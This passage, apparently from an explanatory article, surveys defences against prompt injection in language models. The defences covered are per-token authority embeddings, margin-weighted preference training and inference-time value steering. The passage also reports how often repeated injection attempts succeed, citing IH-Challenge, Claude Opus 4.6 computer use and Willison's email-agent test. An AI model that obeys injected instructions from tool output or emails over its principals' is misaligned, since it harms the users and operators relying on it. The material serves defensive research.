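Independence is doubtful, however, because the 2.87% is an average and some situations are probably much easier to attack than others. If attacks always worked in 2.87% of situations and never in the rest, 100 attempts in one situation would do no better than one. The human test of IH-Challenge also suggests that attempts are not independent. Each attempt against the trained model succeeded 0.4% of the time, so 52 independent attempts should have beaten about 19% of the tasks, but the testers beat 11.7%. Superalign, a website that attributes its figures to Anthropic, gives a clearer example for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer's screen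 without added safeguards. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts 78.6%, when independence would have made success practically certain.

But an attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to succeed on later ones, which raises the overall chance of success. The 95% is therefore only a rough indication of how fast a small failure rate can add up.

### Marking the source of every token

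These methods all train the model on examples to give weight to a role marker. Some researchers instead change how the input represents the source, as StruQ does with its special markers. But a marker appears only at the edges of a message, so the model has to keep track of which message each later word belongs to.

Segment embeddings put the information on every token. To each token's usual vector, Bolliger and Jäger add a second one that depends only on the token's level of authority:

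$$E(x_t) = E_{\text{token}}(x_t) + E_{\text{level}}(h_t)$$

$h_t$ is the level of the message that contains token $x_t$, so the word "refund" has one representation in the shop's rules and another in an order record. A message's wording can't change the second vector, as long as outsiders can't type the markers that the software uses to determine the level.

The vector says where a token came from but not what to do about it, so training is still necessary. Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama 3.1 8B on conflicts between five levels, from platform policy (0) through the developer's prompt, a user's settings and the user's message down to tool output (4). They changed direct preference optimisation so that serious violations count for more. If an instruction at level $j$ challenges one at level $i$, the preference for the right answer has to exceed a margin of

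$$\delta(i,j) = 0.3\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

When tool output conflicts with platform policy, the margin is $0.3 \times 4 \times 4 = 4.8$. When it conflicts with the user's message, the margin is $0.3 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.3$. This version ranked instructions correctly more often than a model given ordinary preference training, and it refused harmless requests half as often. When the team tested the parts separately, the level vectors mainly affected how readily the model refused and had less effect on how accurately it resolved conflicts. Marking the levels separately therefore seems to have helped with ranking less than one might expect, at least in a model of this size.

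Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, edit the cached value vectors of the prompt's tokens without changing the model's weights. Their software finds the parts of each layer where a user's conflicting instruction influences the next word more than the system's instruction does. It then multiplies the values of the system's tokens in those parts by a number above 1 and those of the user's conflicting tokens by a number below 1. In one test, this raised the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 70B followed the system message from 4.9% to 92.0%. Telling the model that it must always follow the constraint raised the share to only 31.7%. The method requires knowing which passages conflict. A simple rule for finding them usually worked about as well, but in one test of the 8-billion-weight Llama it scored 49.0% instead of 79.2%. Attackers would also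 have reason to make these passages hard to find.

Separate marking also can't determine what counts as an instruction. Kariyappa and Suh describe an assistant whose system message forbids sharing project details with outsiders, and which receives an email asking when the company's next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the assistant should report the question, but if the user wants it to answer them, it should treat the question as a request and partly refuse. The email's source and label are the same in both cases, so the model has to use the user's request to tell which case applies.

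Limits on what the model is allowed to do, such as the payment software's check on refund dates, work regardless of how the model ranks instructions. Willison describes a test in which 6,000 attempts failed to get an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and he thinks the labs' training has made such attacks much harder. He still advises against using a model where one successful injection could do irreversible damage.
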